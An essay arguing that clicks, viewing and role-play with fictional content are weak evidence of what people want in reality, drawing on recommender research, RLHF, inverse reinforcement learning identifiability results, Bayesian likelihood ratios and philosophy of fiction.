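# Why engagement with fantasy content is weak evidence of what people actually want

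## Wanting a story and wanting what happens in it

Fantasy content is any imagined scenario that a person enjoys as imagined, such as a film, a novel, a game, a role-play written with a partner or a private daydream. Much of it concerns events that the same person would hate to see happen. Computer systems now infer what people want from what they click, watch and rate, and much of that is fantasy content, so it matters whether enjoying a scenario is evidence of wanting it to happen.

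An ordinary user might be a bookkeeper called Nora, who watches mafia dramas on weeknights and reads dark romance, a genre whose love interest is often a kidnapper or a killer. At weekends she role-plays with a chatbot as the tyrant of an invented city, while the chatbot plays ministers who beg her to spare the grain stores. Her accounts hold several years of engagement, meaning recorded use of content (clicks, viewing time, replies and return visits). A stranger who saw these records could draw four quite different conclusions about her.

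| Possible conclusion | Mafia drama | Tyrant role-play |
|---|---|---|
| She wants more of the content (a content want) | She wants the next episode | She wants another session |
| She wants the depicted events to happen (a real-world want) | She wants crime families to run her city | She wants a real city to suffer under a tyrant |
| She wants to take part | She wants to join a crime family | She wants to be the tyrant |
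| She judges the events good | She thinks the killings are justified | She thinks tyranny is a fair way to govern |

People can want a story without wanting what happens in it. A boxing fan wants real fights to take place but doesn't want to be hit. A smoker wants the cigarette but thinks smoking is bad. In *The Porn Series*, a set of posts for New Zealand's Classification Office, Caitlin (2021) uses the boxing example to explain why being aroused by a scene doesn't necessarily mean wanting to act it out. She adds that most horror fans would not enjoy being stalked by a killer clown.

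A click is direct evidence only of the content want, and even that evidence can mislead. Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020) point out in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value* that people reply to a post because it angers them, click an item to find out what it is, or watch addictive videos out of temptation. They regard an explicit "like" as better evidence than a click that the user values the item. That seems right, but a "like" on a mafia drama is still direct evidence only that the user values the drama. Better signals of this sort make the first row of the table more certain, but not the other three.

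### Systems that learn from choices

Value learning means inferring what people want or value from data about them, so that a machine can act on it. Engineers find it very hard to write values down in a form a computer can use, so having the computer learn them from behaviour is attractive. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the task as learning explicit specifications of values from human demonstrations, meaning examples of people acting. Nora's transcripts show how she plays a tyrant, but it is disputed whether they show anything about how she would govern. In practice, researchers mostly use preferences as a proxy for values. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) annotated 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that 82% used this proxy, while 79% neither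 defined nor described what they meant by values. They built their sample from four much-cited papers, three of them about training on human preferences or feedback, so the share using preferences may be lower in the wider field.

A revealed preference is one that an observer infers from a person's choices, and a stated preference is one that the person reports when asked. The two can diverge. For *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) interviewed 20 young American social media users who wanted high-quality news but often engaged with low-quality posts. They had screened out four people who showed no gap, so the study cannot show how common the gap is. The two kinds of preference also overlap. In *When Exposure Is Not Attention* (2026), a study of personalised news, the category that a reader clicked most was among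 that reader's declared interests for 77% of 698 users, against 55% to 62% in randomised comparisons. Nora has no gap of this kind, because she clicks on mafia dramas and says she likes them when asked. Both express a content want. The same is true of what Ashton and Franklin (2022) call a guilty pleasure, where someone enjoys a film and wishes they didn't, since the enjoyment and the regret both concern the film. According to *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020), revealed preferences give reliable information only about choices that people meet in real life, and Nora has never had to choose whether to take control of a city, as characters in these dramas do.

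A recommender system is software that picks and ranks items for a user, mostly by predicting engagement. It estimates how likely each item is to lead to an outcome such as a click or a purchase, then ranks the items by that estimate (ACM Europe Digital Humanism Summer School teaching slides, 2026). *Large Language Models, and LLM-Based Agents, Should Be Used* (2024) lists mouse-overs, scroll pauses, clicks, likes and reposts among the usual inputs, and objects that such behaviour is an unreliable guide to considered preferences, the choices people would make with adequate information, better options and enough self-control. This objection is fair for outrage in a news feed but applies less well to Nora, who might be fully informed and perfectly self-controlled and still pick the mafia drama. A system that only predicts her next episode makes no mistake about her, but someone who treats the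 prediction as knowledge of what is good for her or what she wants from the world can. Khosrowi and Beck (2026), in *Like It or Not*, argue that research on recommenders encourages this step because it describes the systems as estimating preferences in order to recommend good items, without a coherent account of how preference, choice and welfare are related.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, trains a model towards answers that people prefer. Typically the model writes two answers to one prompt and a rater picks the better one. Developers use many such picks to train a second model, the reward model, to score answers, then adjust the first model so that its answers score higher. Smart and colleagues trace this procedure to revealed preference theory in economics, which is based on the premise that an observer can infer an agent's values or goals from behaviour. Suppose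 Nora sees two continuations of her scene and chooses the one in which the ministers grovel more convincingly. Within the fictional frame, the shared understanding that what is said is make-believe, she has chosen the better scene, but her pick would look the same if she had chosen the events she wanted to happen in real life.

### Watching, role-playing and daydreaming

Nora's hobbies differ in who decides what happens. A screenwriter put the murders in the mafia drama, and Nora can't choose a version without them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fiction* (2019) describes the philosopher Kendall Walton's view that a work of fiction is a prop in a game of make-believe, like tree stumps that stand for bears in a children's game, and that it prescribes what its audience is to imagine. On this view, Nora imagines the murders because the drama prescribes it. Walton does not count a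 daydream as fiction, even when it is spoken aloud, because it doesn't require an audience to imagine anything. Nora makes up everything in her daydreams, so they might be the best evidence of the three about her inclinations, but they leave no record for a machine to read. In the role-play, Nora and the chatbot both decide what happens, as when she doubles the grain tax and the chatbot adds the riot.

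Taking part in a fantasy may bring the imagined want closer to a real one, for a reason Fisher (2023) gives in slides for a colloquium at the Collège de France. A player in virtual reality presses real buttons and makes real gestures, and imagines these to be actions in the virtual world. The mental states the player takes on therefore guide real movements, which makes them more like ordinary beliefs and desires than imagining usually is. Philosophers often describe imagination as having no direct connection to action. Fisher concludes that it is more plausible here that imagined attitudes "leak" into the player's own. If that is right, Nora's role-play is somewhat better evidence about her than her viewing is. But Fisher argues only about what is plausible, and a person typing orders to imaginary ministers is much less immersed than one in a headset.

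Degree of control does not give a simple ranking either. McCormick (2020) observes in *The Value of a Free and Wandering Mind* that people choose a film or a book deliberately, whereas one image in a daydream leads to the next with little conscious thought. She also notes that studies of whether violent imaginings affect conduct are almost all about consuming violent or pornographic images, and rarely about the images people make up themselves. Applying findings about viewers to daydreamers, or to people who role-play, therefore requires further argument.

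Young (2025), in *On the Morality of Enjoying Simulated Rape with Robots*, holds that the medium makes no moral difference, even for simulated sexual violence. The moral difference depends on whether someone enjoys the simulation as a simulation or as a substitute for the real thing. Young is concerned with blame, but both kinds of enjoyment can leave the same log, so someone working from records may be unable to tell them apart.

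### Freud's fulfilled wishes

The best-known case for reading fantasies as wishes is Sigmund Freud's "Creative Writers and Day-Dreaming", which he gave as a talk in Vienna in 1907 and published in 1908. *On "Creative Writers and Day-Dreaming" by Sigmund Freud (1908)* (Zittoun, 2019) reprints the essay with a commentary. Freud argues that people have to give up play as they grow up, and fantasise instead. He claims that only unsatisfied people fantasise and that "every single phantasy is the fulfilment of a wish". He divides the wishes into two main groups, ambitious and erotic. In his account, something in the present stirs a wish, the person remembers a time, usually in childhood, when it was fulfilled, and the fantasy pictures a future in which it is fulfilled again.

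Freud extends the account to popular fiction. The hero of such novels survives every shipwreck, and every woman falls in love with him. Freud thinks this shows that the hero represents the daydreamer's ego. Readers would find the author's bare daydream repellent or dull, but when the author disguises it and adds the pleasures of form, they can enjoy their own daydreams without shame. The books on Nora's shelf fit this account fairly well, since everyone obeys the mafia boss and the captor in the dark romance wants only the heroine.

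Yet even if we accept Freud's whole theory, it does not support inferring what someone wants from the plot of their fantasy. In his own example, a poor orphan on his way to ask for a job daydreams that he becomes indispensable to the employer, marries the daughter and inherits the business. Freud says that in this fantasy the boy regains the protective home and loving parents of his early childhood. A machine that concluded from the daydream that the boy wanted to be a company director would have missed most of what he wanted. Similarly, Nora's tyrant might express a wish that someone at work would listen to her. Freud also concedes that many things which "if they were real, could give no enjoyment" can be enjoyable in fantasy.

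If fantasies can disguise wishes, Nora's denial that she wants to rule anybody counts for little, because a Freudian can reply that she has repressed the wish. The surface of the fantasy also counts for little, so an observer can attribute almost any wish to her. According to Zittoun, the Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky objected that explaining art by unconscious motives ignores the social influences on its choice of topics. Nora, for example, may have started the mafia drama because everyone in her office was watching it.

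Other critics doubt that a fantasy must reflect a wish about reality. The philosopher Christopher Cherry, in *The Inward and the Outward* (1985), wonders whether some of the wishes that dreams are said to fulfil exist only in the dreams. McCormick adopts his distinction between surrogate fantasies, which stand in for something the person would like to happen, and autonomous fantasies, which the person does not want to come true. To tell them apart, she imagines a genie offering to make the fantasy real, an offer that some people would accept and others would decline. She admits that the test is imperfect, since a person might decline because other desires outweigh a real desire to hurt someone. If Nora refused, that would show that she does not, on balance, want a tyranny, but some part of her might still be drawn to one.

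In *It's nice and wise to fantasize*, Cappelli accepts only that part of Freud's case. She argues that fantasy gives people direct access to what they find immediately attractive, but does not settle whether they want it in real life, because someone absorbed in a pleasant imagining sets aside the question of what the reality would be like. Her examples are small, such as an ambitious businesswoman who loves to imagine going to bed straight after lunch but does not really want to go. Nora's tyranny is pleasant in the same selective way, since people starve in it only if she finds the scene interesting.

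The thesis is that engagement with fantasy content is weak evidence of real-world wants. The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *What Does it Mean to Give Someone What They Want?* (2022), a notice about an article on recommender systems, reports the stronger claim that watching someone's choices cannot tell us what they want. That goes too far for fantasy content. Caitlin grants that people commonly fantasise about things they do want, and a person who hoped to run a protection racket would probably enjoy mafia dramas. But many people with no such hope enjoy them too, so the strength of the evidence depends on how much likelier the first group is to watch than the second, a comparison called a likelihood ratio. The thesis would be false if surveys found that an appetite for mafia dramas was rare except among people who wanted organised crime to flourish.

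Repetition is the feature of an engagement log most likely to persuade an observer that someone wants what happens in a story, and not only the story. McCormick concedes that when someone fantasises about one thing constantly, it becomes hard to see how it could stay out of their actual motives. But engagement logs are full of repetition, and Nora's sixty hours of one crime family may only reflect the length of the series, which has sixty episodes.

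## How much a choice of fiction can reveal

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which a viewing record should change an observer's mind, whether it holds one episode or sixty. Let W be the hypothesis that a person wants the depicted events to happen, here that crime families run the city, and let E be the observation that the person watches mafia dramas. In the odds form, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003) sets out, the rule is:

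P(W | E) / P(not W | E) = [P(W) / P(not W)] × [P(E | W) / P(E | not W)]

P stands for probability and the vertical bar for "given", so P(E | W) is the probability that someone who has the want watches the genre. The left-hand side is the odds that a viewer has the want. P(W) / P(not W) is the odds before anyone looks at the viewing record, and P(E | W) / P(E | not W) is the likelihood ratio. A likelihood ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

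The probability P(E | W) is at most 1, so the likelihood ratio is at most 1 / P(E | not W). This limit is useful because an observer can apply it without knowing how often people who want organised crime to flourish choose fiction about it.

Suppose 1% of people have the want, and 70% of people without it watch mafia dramas. In a town of 1,000 people, 10 have the want, and 693 of the other 990 watch. Even if all 10 people with the want watch too, they make up only 10 of the 703 viewers, or about 1.4%. Watching raises the odds that someone has the want by a factor of at most 1 / 0.7, or about 1.43.

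The true ratio may be well below the limit. If people who admire real crime families are as likely to watch the dramas as anyone else, 70% of them watch, so the ratio is 1 and Nora's viewing is no evidence either way. If only half of them watch because they find the dramas unrealistic, the ratio is 0.71, and her viewing is slight evidence against her having the desire.

Repeated viewing doesn't remove the limit. An observer should treat Nora's sixty episodes as one observation, because watching one episode of a series makes people more likely to watch the next, and then ask how many people without the want finish the series. If 35% do, finishing it has a ratio of at most 2.86, compared with 1.43 for watching the genre at all. Treating each episode as separate evidence would mean multiplying 1.43 by itself sixty times, which gives about two billion. That multiplication would be correct only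 if watching one episode made watching the next no more likely, both among people with the want and among people without it.

### Rare tastes

The limit is loose for content with a small audience.

| Share of people without the want who watch | Highest possible likelihood ratio | Highest possible final probability, starting from 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1.43 | 1.4% |
| 20% | 5 | 4.8% |
| 2% | 50 | 34% |
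| 0.2% | 500 | 83% |

A rare taste may therefore be stronger evidence than a common one. According to the encyclopedia, if a hypothesis makes two observations equally probable, the one that is less probable overall gives the hypothesis more support. Suppose people who want a militia to take over their city are equally likely to watch a popular war film and a real militia's little-known recruitment film. Watching the recruitment film is then much better evidence that someone wants a takeover, because hardly anyone else watches it.

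But the condition often fails. A ratio of 50 requires everyone with the want to watch something that only 2% of other people watch, and most people with the want may never have heard of it. If only 4% of people with the want watch it, the ratio is 2 and the final probability is about 2%. An opera about the murder of a king has a small audience mainly because few people like opera, whether they are republicans or royalists. Someone who flags users for unusual tastes needs evidence that those tastes are more common among people with the want than among other people.

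### Two meanings of "weak evidence"

People call evidence weak for two different reasons. Its likelihood ratio may be near 1, or the hypothesis may remain improbable even after the evidence is considered. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Bayes' Theorem*, 3% of a population uses heroin, and a drug test correctly identifies 95% of users and 90% of non-users. A positive result has a likelihood ratio of 9.5 and raises the probability that a randomly chosen person is a user from 3% to 22.7%. The result is strong evidence of heroin use, even though the person is probably not a user. The supplement describes the base-rate fallacy as the mistake of treating a large increase in probability as if it were a high probability.

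Someone can be very likely to want what a story shows even when choosing that story is no evidence of it. Perhaps 95% of people want the police to catch murderers, and detective dramas are equally popular with the other 5%. The likelihood ratio is then 1, so learning that someone watches detective dramas leaves the probability that they want this at 95%.

To call engagement with fantasy content weak evidence is to make a claim about the likelihood ratio. The final probability that Nora, who watches the mafia drama, wants rule by crime families is also low, but mostly because few people want that. In a city where half the population wanted it, the same ratio of 1.43 would give a final probability of 59%, even though her viewing would be no stronger as evidence.

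According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on confirmation, if an observation makes a hypothesis more probable, the absence of that observation must make the hypothesis less probable. The entry gives an example from the psychologist Robyn Dawes, in which a forensic psychiatrist counts a child's report of abuse as evidence of the father's guilt, but would also have counted the child's failure to report any. A Freudian interpreter who reads a wish into Nora's love of mafia dramas, and a repressed wish into her sister's refusal to watch them, makes the same error. The interpreter may have other grounds for believing that both women probably have the wish, but watching and refusing to watch can't both make it more probable.

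Forensic scientists have a practical way to keep the likelihood ratio separate from the base rate. Slides from NIST, the US standards institute, present a European guideline under which an expert assigns a likelihood ratio to the findings and gives no opinion on the competing propositions themselves. An analyst of viewing records could do the same and leave the base rate to whoever has evidence about it, although finding the ratio would be harder than keeping the two separate.

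### Why more viewing data does not help

An audience count limits the ratio, but calculating the ratio also requires knowing how many people with the want watch, and viewing records don't show who has the want. Let u(event, mode) be the value, or utility, that a person places on an event, where the mode is either fiction or reality. Suppose Nora can role-play a tyranny or a harvest festival. If u(tyranny, fiction) is 8 and u(festival, fiction) is 3, she chooses the tyranny. She would make the same choice whether u(tyranny, reality) were −100 or +100, because she compares only the two fictional values.

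Choices among fictions therefore constrain u(event, fiction) but not u(event, reality). Another ten thousand role-play sessions would show more exactly which scenes Nora prefers, but each session would be equally probable whether she dreaded real tyranny or longed for it. Statisticians would say that the sessions fail to identify her real-world values, because different values would produce the same data, however much was collected.

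The likelihood ratio can differ from 1 only if fictional and real-world values vary together across people. It is plausible that they do, and that people who would welcome a real tyranny tend to get more pleasure from an imagined one. But an observer can check this only with people whose real-world wants are known in some other way.

The simplest way to write down such a connection is a linking assumption:

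u(event, reality) = a · u(event, fiction) + error

Here a is how much real-world value rises when fictional value rises by one unit, and the error covers everything else that affects what someone wants. If a is 1 and the errors are small, Nora's role-play is a good guide to her politics. If a is 0, it is no guide, and if a is negative, people tend to dislike in reality what they enjoy imagining. To estimate a, a researcher has to observe the same people in both fiction and real life.

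Even then, one value of *a* is unlikely to hold for every kind of event. Nora envies the characters in the mafia drama their long family lunches, and would probably enjoy them in real life. Researchers could estimate *a* for lunches quite easily, since people choose real lunches every day. But almost nobody gets to choose whether a tyrant rules a city, so to estimate *a* for tyranny, researchers would have to rely on what people say they want. The estimate for lunches would be a poor substitute.

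*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) compares the choices that language models with assigned personas make in several strategic games. Preferences inferred from one game predicted those in another about as well as the personas' instructions did. The researchers could test this link only because they had choices from both games. Their finding covers transfer between games, which is a much smaller step than transfer from a game to the real world.

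When nobody can estimate the link, a researcher can still assume limits on it and calculate the range of possible results. *A Sensitivity Framework for Assessing External Validity* (2026) does this for experiments whose results someone wants to apply at new sites, by varying the effect of local conditions within limits. The same limits can give a narrow range for one new site and leave another almost completely open, depending on which conditions the original experiments covered. For Nora, the method would probably give a fairly narrow range for lunches and a range for tyranny that includes both loving it and hating it.

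### What inverse reinforcement learning can recover

Inverse reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, infers what someone is trying to achieve from what they do. It takes a policy, which is a rule for which action the person takes in each situation, and produces a reward function, which scores each action in each situation by how much the person gains from it. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys the method together with its older counterpart in economics. Its largest practical example comes from Google Maps, where researchers inferred travellers' route preferences from 110 million trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16% to 24%. The researchers used choices of routes to recommend routes, much as a streaming service uses choices of dramas to recommend dramas.

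Even in such favourable cases, many reward functions fit the same behaviour. Take any reward function r(s, a) for action a in situation s, and replace it with:

r(s, a) + β · E[h(s′)] − h(s)

In this formula, s′ is the next situation, E[h(s′)] is the average of h over the situations that might come next, β is a number below 1 by which the person discounts the future, and h is any function. The change adds a bonus when the person reaches a situation and deducts it when they leave. Over a whole course of action, the bonuses and deductions cancel except for an amount that depends only on the starting point, so the person has no reason to choose differently. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) concludes that no estimation method can distinguish two such reward functions using behaviour alone.

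Researchers usually deal with this by adding a convention, such as that one action always has a known reward. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) explains that such a convention picks out one reward function from all those that fit the behaviour. That function may still not be the true one. Rawat and Rust warn that when the convention is wrong, a model can fit past behaviour perfectly and still mispredict what people do once their circumstances change.

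Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that if people choose in the slightly random way that two standard models assume, all the reward functions that fit their behaviour rank courses of action identically, as long as the environment stays the same. This ambiguity should therefore matter little to a service that uses Nora's past viewing to choose her next drama. But if actions have different consequences in a new environment, even in a single situation, the guarantee no longer holds, and reward functions that fit equally well in the old environment can be as far apart in the new one as Skalse and Abate's measure of distance allows. Going from fiction to reality changes the consequences of almost every action. When Nora orders the grain stores burned, the chatbot writes a paragraph about smoke, but in a real city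 the same order would cause people to starve.

Behaviour also doesn't determine the reward a person would get from things they never do. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves this for a general class of problems. Nora has never governed anything, so an observer can assign any reward to her governing without contradicting her records.

Cao and colleagues proved a more hopeful result, which Rawat and Rust include in their survey. If an observer sees someone act in two environments where actions have sufficiently different consequences, the observer can recover the reward function up to a constant. This is the closest formal parallel to observing Nora in both fiction and reality. However, the proof assumes that she has the same reward function in both environments, which is the point in dispute. Watching her play a tyrant and then a pirate would give an observer two environments,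 but both would be fictional.

A system that doesn't record the mode can also misread people's values. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on how people travel, warns that when a model leaves out something that affects choices, the reward it learns can reflect people's beliefs and constraints as well as their preferences. A model of travellers that ignored road closures might treat avoidance of a closed road as dislike of it. Similarly, if a log records that Nora ordered an execution but not that she was playing, a model may attribute the order to her values rather than to the fiction.

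Assuming that Nora is very rational doesn't help either. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) analyses a case in which one action is the best choice under two different goals. Seeing the action once cannot raise the probability of the true goal above one half, however rational the observer assumes the person to be. Pressing play on a mafia drama is the best choice for someone who likes the drama, whether they hate crime or like it.

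### Preferences and the planner behind them

These results all assume that the observer knows roughly how people turn wants into choices. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) drop that assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They represent a person by a reward function R and a planner p, which stands for all the person's rationality, habits and biases. The planner turns the reward function into the policy π, written p(R) = π. An observer sees only π and has to work out both p and R.

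Their first theorem is that for any policy and any reward function whatsoever, some planner connects the two. The proof takes one line, since a planner that ignores the reward function and always produces the observed policy will do. If Nora watches a mafia drama every weeknight, an observer could explain it in any of these ways:

- She wants nothing, and her planner simply has her watch mafia dramas.
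- She wants only to do exactly what she does, and she plans perfectly.
- She wants to do anything else, and her planner always picks the worst option.

The last explanation is an instance of a general trick. An observer can take any sensible account of a person, reverse every reward, and reverse the planner so that it picks what the person likes least, and the predicted behaviour stays the same. Mistakes about which account is right could be serious. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier result to show that, whatever a machine does on a person's behalf, some reward function that fits the person's behaviour makes the loss at least half the worst possible loss.

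Scientists normally reject such contrived explanations because simpler ones are available. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, and find that the contrived explanations are among the simplest, hardly longer than a description of the behaviour itself. A reversed explanation is about as short as the original. A sensible account of a person has to include much more, such as how strongly an irrelevant number affects what the person will pay for chocolate, and why it has less effect on what they will pay for wine.

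The claim that sensible accounts are longer is the weakest part of the argument, and Armstrong and Mindermann present it as a conjecture. A sensible account might be long and still be the shortest way to generate behaviour as complicated as a human's. Physicists also split what they observe into laws and starting conditions, and they too could choose contrived splits, but few people conclude that simplicity is useless in physics. These objections don't affect the first theorem, because it doesn't rely on simplicity.

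A preference for simplicity could do harm in the case of fiction. A single set of values covering both fiction and reality has a shorter description than two separate sets. A system that had data only from Nora's role-play and favoured the shorter description would therefore tend to set u(event, reality) equal to u(event, fiction) and infer that she wants a tyranny.

The problem with fiction still differs from the one Armstrong and Mindermann describe. Even if an observer knew exactly how Nora plans, her choices among stories would not establish what she values in the real world. Their result implies that observing her in reality as well might not be enough, because she could want to rule a city but be too timid to try. They note that seeing a person in many environments need not show what the person wants if the observer doesn't know how rational they are. Solving either problem requires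 an assumption that can't be inferred from the behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative because they include judgements about what counts as acting reasonably.

Later work has mostly tried to supply assumptions of this kind. *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (2022) restates the result in terms of information: the planner and reward function together contain more information than the policy does, but anyone who knows both the policy and the planner can deduce the preferences. *More Than Irrational* (2025) fills in part of the planner by assuming that people act on imperfect memories, and infers the details from their behaviour, though it concedes that its memory model is probably too simple for realistic agents. Researchers could use a model like this to infer that Nora watched an episode twice because she had forgotten it, but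 not whether she would like to be ruled by its characters.

*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) takes a more cautious approach. It examines what an agent might do in changed conditions under any of the explanations that fit its past behaviour, rather than choosing one. Skalse and Abate doubt that any model of how people choose will ever be completely accurate, so they study how wrong a model can be before inferences from it become unreliable.

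People infer what others want from their behaviour every day, and they often agree about the answer. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that they did not learn from observing behaviour. When Nora tells her colleagues that she spent Saturday starving an imaginary city, they don't think she wants to starve a real one, because they already assume that people seldom want to do in real life what they do in play.

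## What viewers want when they side with a fictional villain

Nora's colleagues might be less sure if they watched an episode with her. When the police raid a house and the head of the crime family runs, she says she wants him to get away. That sounds like a desire about a criminal, not just about a television programme. If it is the same kind of desire she has about real people, her viewing may reveal more about what she wants in the real world than her colleagues assume.

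Philosophers came to this problem through an older one about emotion.

### The paradox of fiction

The paradox of fiction is the puzzle of how we can feel for characters we know do not exist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emotional Responses to Fiction* presents it as three claims that cannot all be true:

- People often have genuine emotions about fiction.
- They do not believe that fictional characters exist.
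- People can have genuine emotions only about things they believe to exist.

The philosopher Colin Radford raised the puzzle in different words in 1975. He accepted a version of each claim and concluded that being moved by fiction "involves us in inconsistency and so incoherence". On one reading, he meant that such feelings should stop when we remember that their object is invented, just as grief for a sister should stop when we learn that she is alive. Radford thought people were often incoherent in this way, for example when they cheer for a team from the sofa knowing that it makes no difference to the game.

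Kendall Walton, who treats fiction as a prop in a game of make-believe, rejected the first claim. In his best-known example, Charles watches a film in which a green slime rushes towards him. His heart pounds and he grips his chair, but he knows there is no slime. In 1978 Walton argued that Charles is not afraid, because he does not believe he is in danger. Scarantino (2026), in *How Emotions about Fictional Objects Motivate Behavior*, describes how Walton later changed the argument. In Walton's later example, a rabid dog attacked Frances when she was a child, and she now fears even gentle old Fido, although she lets her children play with him. She is afraid without believing that Fido is dangerous, so fear does not require a belief in danger.

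By 1990 Walton therefore based his argument on action. Frances runs away from dogs, whereas Charles has no inclination to leave the cinema. Walton concluded that Charles has only quasi-fear, which feels like fear and has the same effects on the body but does not move him to act. He accepted that quasi-emotions are emotions of a sort, but held that they differ in kind from ordinary fear or pity.

Many philosophers reject the third claim instead. Some hold that a vivid thought is enough for an emotion, so a viewer can be terrified of a demon just by thinking about it. According to Scarantino, emotion theorists now widely accept that a person need only appraise something as dangerous to fear it, and that they can do so without believing it is dangerous. This seems the best reply, because Frances shows that we need it outside fiction too.

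The reply explains how Nora can be anxious about a man she knows to be invented, but not why she is anxious for him rather than for the police. Langland-Hassan (2020), in *Explaining Imagination*, describes two baseball fans who see the same home run, which delights one and saddens the other. They agree about what happened but wanted different things. Some philosophers think imagining can produce emotion without any desire. But most participants in this debate think Nora must be in some state like desire, and they disagree about what it is.

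### Tony Soprano and the imagined want

The standard example, from Tyler Doggett and Andy Egan's 2007 paper *Wanting Things You Don't Want*, is *The Sopranos*, an American television series about Tony Soprano, the head of a New Jersey mafia family. *Desire-Like Imagination* (Kind 2016), a survey of the debate, describes the end of the fifth season, when the police raid another mobster's home and Tony flees on foot. Viewers want him to escape, yet a typical viewer knows that Tony does not exist and has no general wish for mob bosses to escape the police.

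Doggett and Egan conclude that the viewer has an i-desire, not a desire, for Tony to escape. An i-desire is a proposed imaginative counterpart of desire, just as imagining is the counterpart of belief. Gregory Currie and Ian Ravenscroft had already defended the idea in 2002, arguing that people who imagine themselves in another situation can try out desires as well as beliefs. A child pretending that a bed is a spaceship imagines that it can fly and, in the same way, "wants" to fire the rockets.

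An i-desire is not a kind of desire, and it differs from imagining that one has a desire. If Nora imagines that she wants the boss to escape, she is imagining something about herself, whereas an i-desire for his escape is about him.

The best argument for i-desires comes from stories that make people sad. In E. B. White's *Charlotte's Web*, a spider, Charlotte, befriends a pig, Wilbur, and dies at the end. A reader who wants Charlotte to live may still not want White to have written a different ending, because Charlotte's death teaches Wilbur about life and renewal, or because White knows better how the story should go. If both wants were real desires about how the book should end, one would be frustrated, and we would expect the reader to be disappointed with the book or ambivalent about it. Many readers are neither. On Doggett and Egan's account, the reader desires that the book stay as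 it is and i-desires that Charlotte live. These do not conflict, just as imagining rain does not conflict with believing that the sky is clear.

Supporters also argue that since most philosophers accept that imagining is a separate state from believing, they need a reason to deny that desire has an imaginative counterpart too. Currie also uses these "i-desires" to explain why readers refuse to go along with some moral claims in stories.

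The main objection is that, as Kind finds, supporters have not explained how an i-desire can make a child at play climb onto the bed but leave a theatre audience in its seats. Another is that if i-desires exist, people are regularly wrong about their own minds. People can usually tell whether they believe something or are only imagining it, but viewers who root for Tony think they want his escape in the ordinary sense. Doggett and Egan admit that they cannot explain why ordinary people have no notion of an i-desire.

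### A want about the story

Langland-Hassan defends a second account, the change-of-content view, on which viewers have ordinary desires about what happens in the fiction. On this view, a viewer who wants Tony to escape has a real desire that he escape in *The Sopranos*. People leave out the words "in *The Sopranos*" because their listeners already know what they mean, just as they say "Mike" when only one Mike is standing for election.

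The best evidence for this view comes from a case that Currie invented to support i-desires. He imagines watching a BBC drama in which an assassin hunts Margaret Thatcher, and hoping that the assassin succeeds. If the real Thatcher then ran into the room and somebody murdered her, Currie would be horrified, and his hope about the drama would remain unfulfilled. Langland-Hassan adds a case in which the fictional want and the real-world want agree. Someone watching a film in which terrorists seize Buckingham Palace wants the palace to be free of terrorists. Learning from the news that the real palace is safe doesn't relieve the suspense, because the viewer's desire is about the palace in the film.

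Currie would explain both cases by saying that events in the story satisfy an i-desire, even though it does not refer to the story. Langland-Hassan replies with a second Thatcher film. Suppose a viewer wants the assassin to succeed in one film and fail in the other. If neither i-desire refers to a film, the viewer has an i-desire that Thatcher die and another that she live, and so should feel torn. But the viewer has no reason to feel torn, since both films could end as the viewer hopes. To tell the two wants apart, we have to say which film each is about. Once we do that, ordinary desires explain the case equally well, and we no longer need i-desires.

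This argument is persuasive, but *Charlotte's Web* is an awkward case for the change-of-content view. If wanting Charlotte to live means wanting the book to be one in which she lives, the reader both wants and does not want White's ending. Langland-Hassan accepts this result and says that tragedy often divides people in this way. He borrows a comparison from Kind's *The Puzzle of Imaginative Desire* (2011), in which a mother firmly wants her son to go away to university, and wouldn't change his enrolment, but also wants him to stay at home. Her conflicting desires don't make her irrational.

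The comparison works for readers who feel divided. But supporters of i-desires insist that they feel no conflict about how the book should end, and Langland-Hassan admits that the two sides have reached a standoff. People have desires they would never act on, so a reader who refuses to change the ending may still partly want it changed.

Currie once also objected that thinking of a story as a story calms us down. For example, a parent tells a frightened child that it is only make-believe. Langland-Hassan answers that a baseball fan can be in agony over a game while knowing that it is a game. Saying "it's only a game" helps because it makes the fan compare the game with more important things.

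### A want about someone who does not exist

Kind and Spaulding (2015), in *Imagination, Desire, and Rationality*, think both accounts are needlessly complicated. On their view, the viewer has a real desire that Tony escape. This desire is about Tony rather than the programme, and it is no stranger than many other desires about things that are not actual. Kind points out that people wish they could introduce their children to a grandfather who has died, hope that grandchildren not yet born will be happy, and wish that a ballot measure that passed had failed.

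Kind's best argument comes from watching *Peter Pan* with her four-year-old son. The fairy Tinker Bell is dying, and the boy, who does not fully understand that the play is pretend, says he doesn't want her to die. Kind says she doesn't either. They seem to want the same thing. On the change-of-content view they do not, because the boy's desire is about a fairy and his mother's is about a play. If she has only an i-desire, they are not even in the same type of mental state.

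Doggett and Egan object that Tony can escape only if the programme makes him escape, so anyone who wants him to escape ought rationally to want the programme to make that happen. If they are right, the account has the same difficulty with *Charlotte's Web* as the change-of-content view. Spaulding denies that rational people must want whatever their desires require. She wants to go running early but doesn't want to wake up early, even though running early requires it. If that were irrational, most people would be irrational most of the time. A reader can therefore want Charlotte to live without wanting the book to be different.

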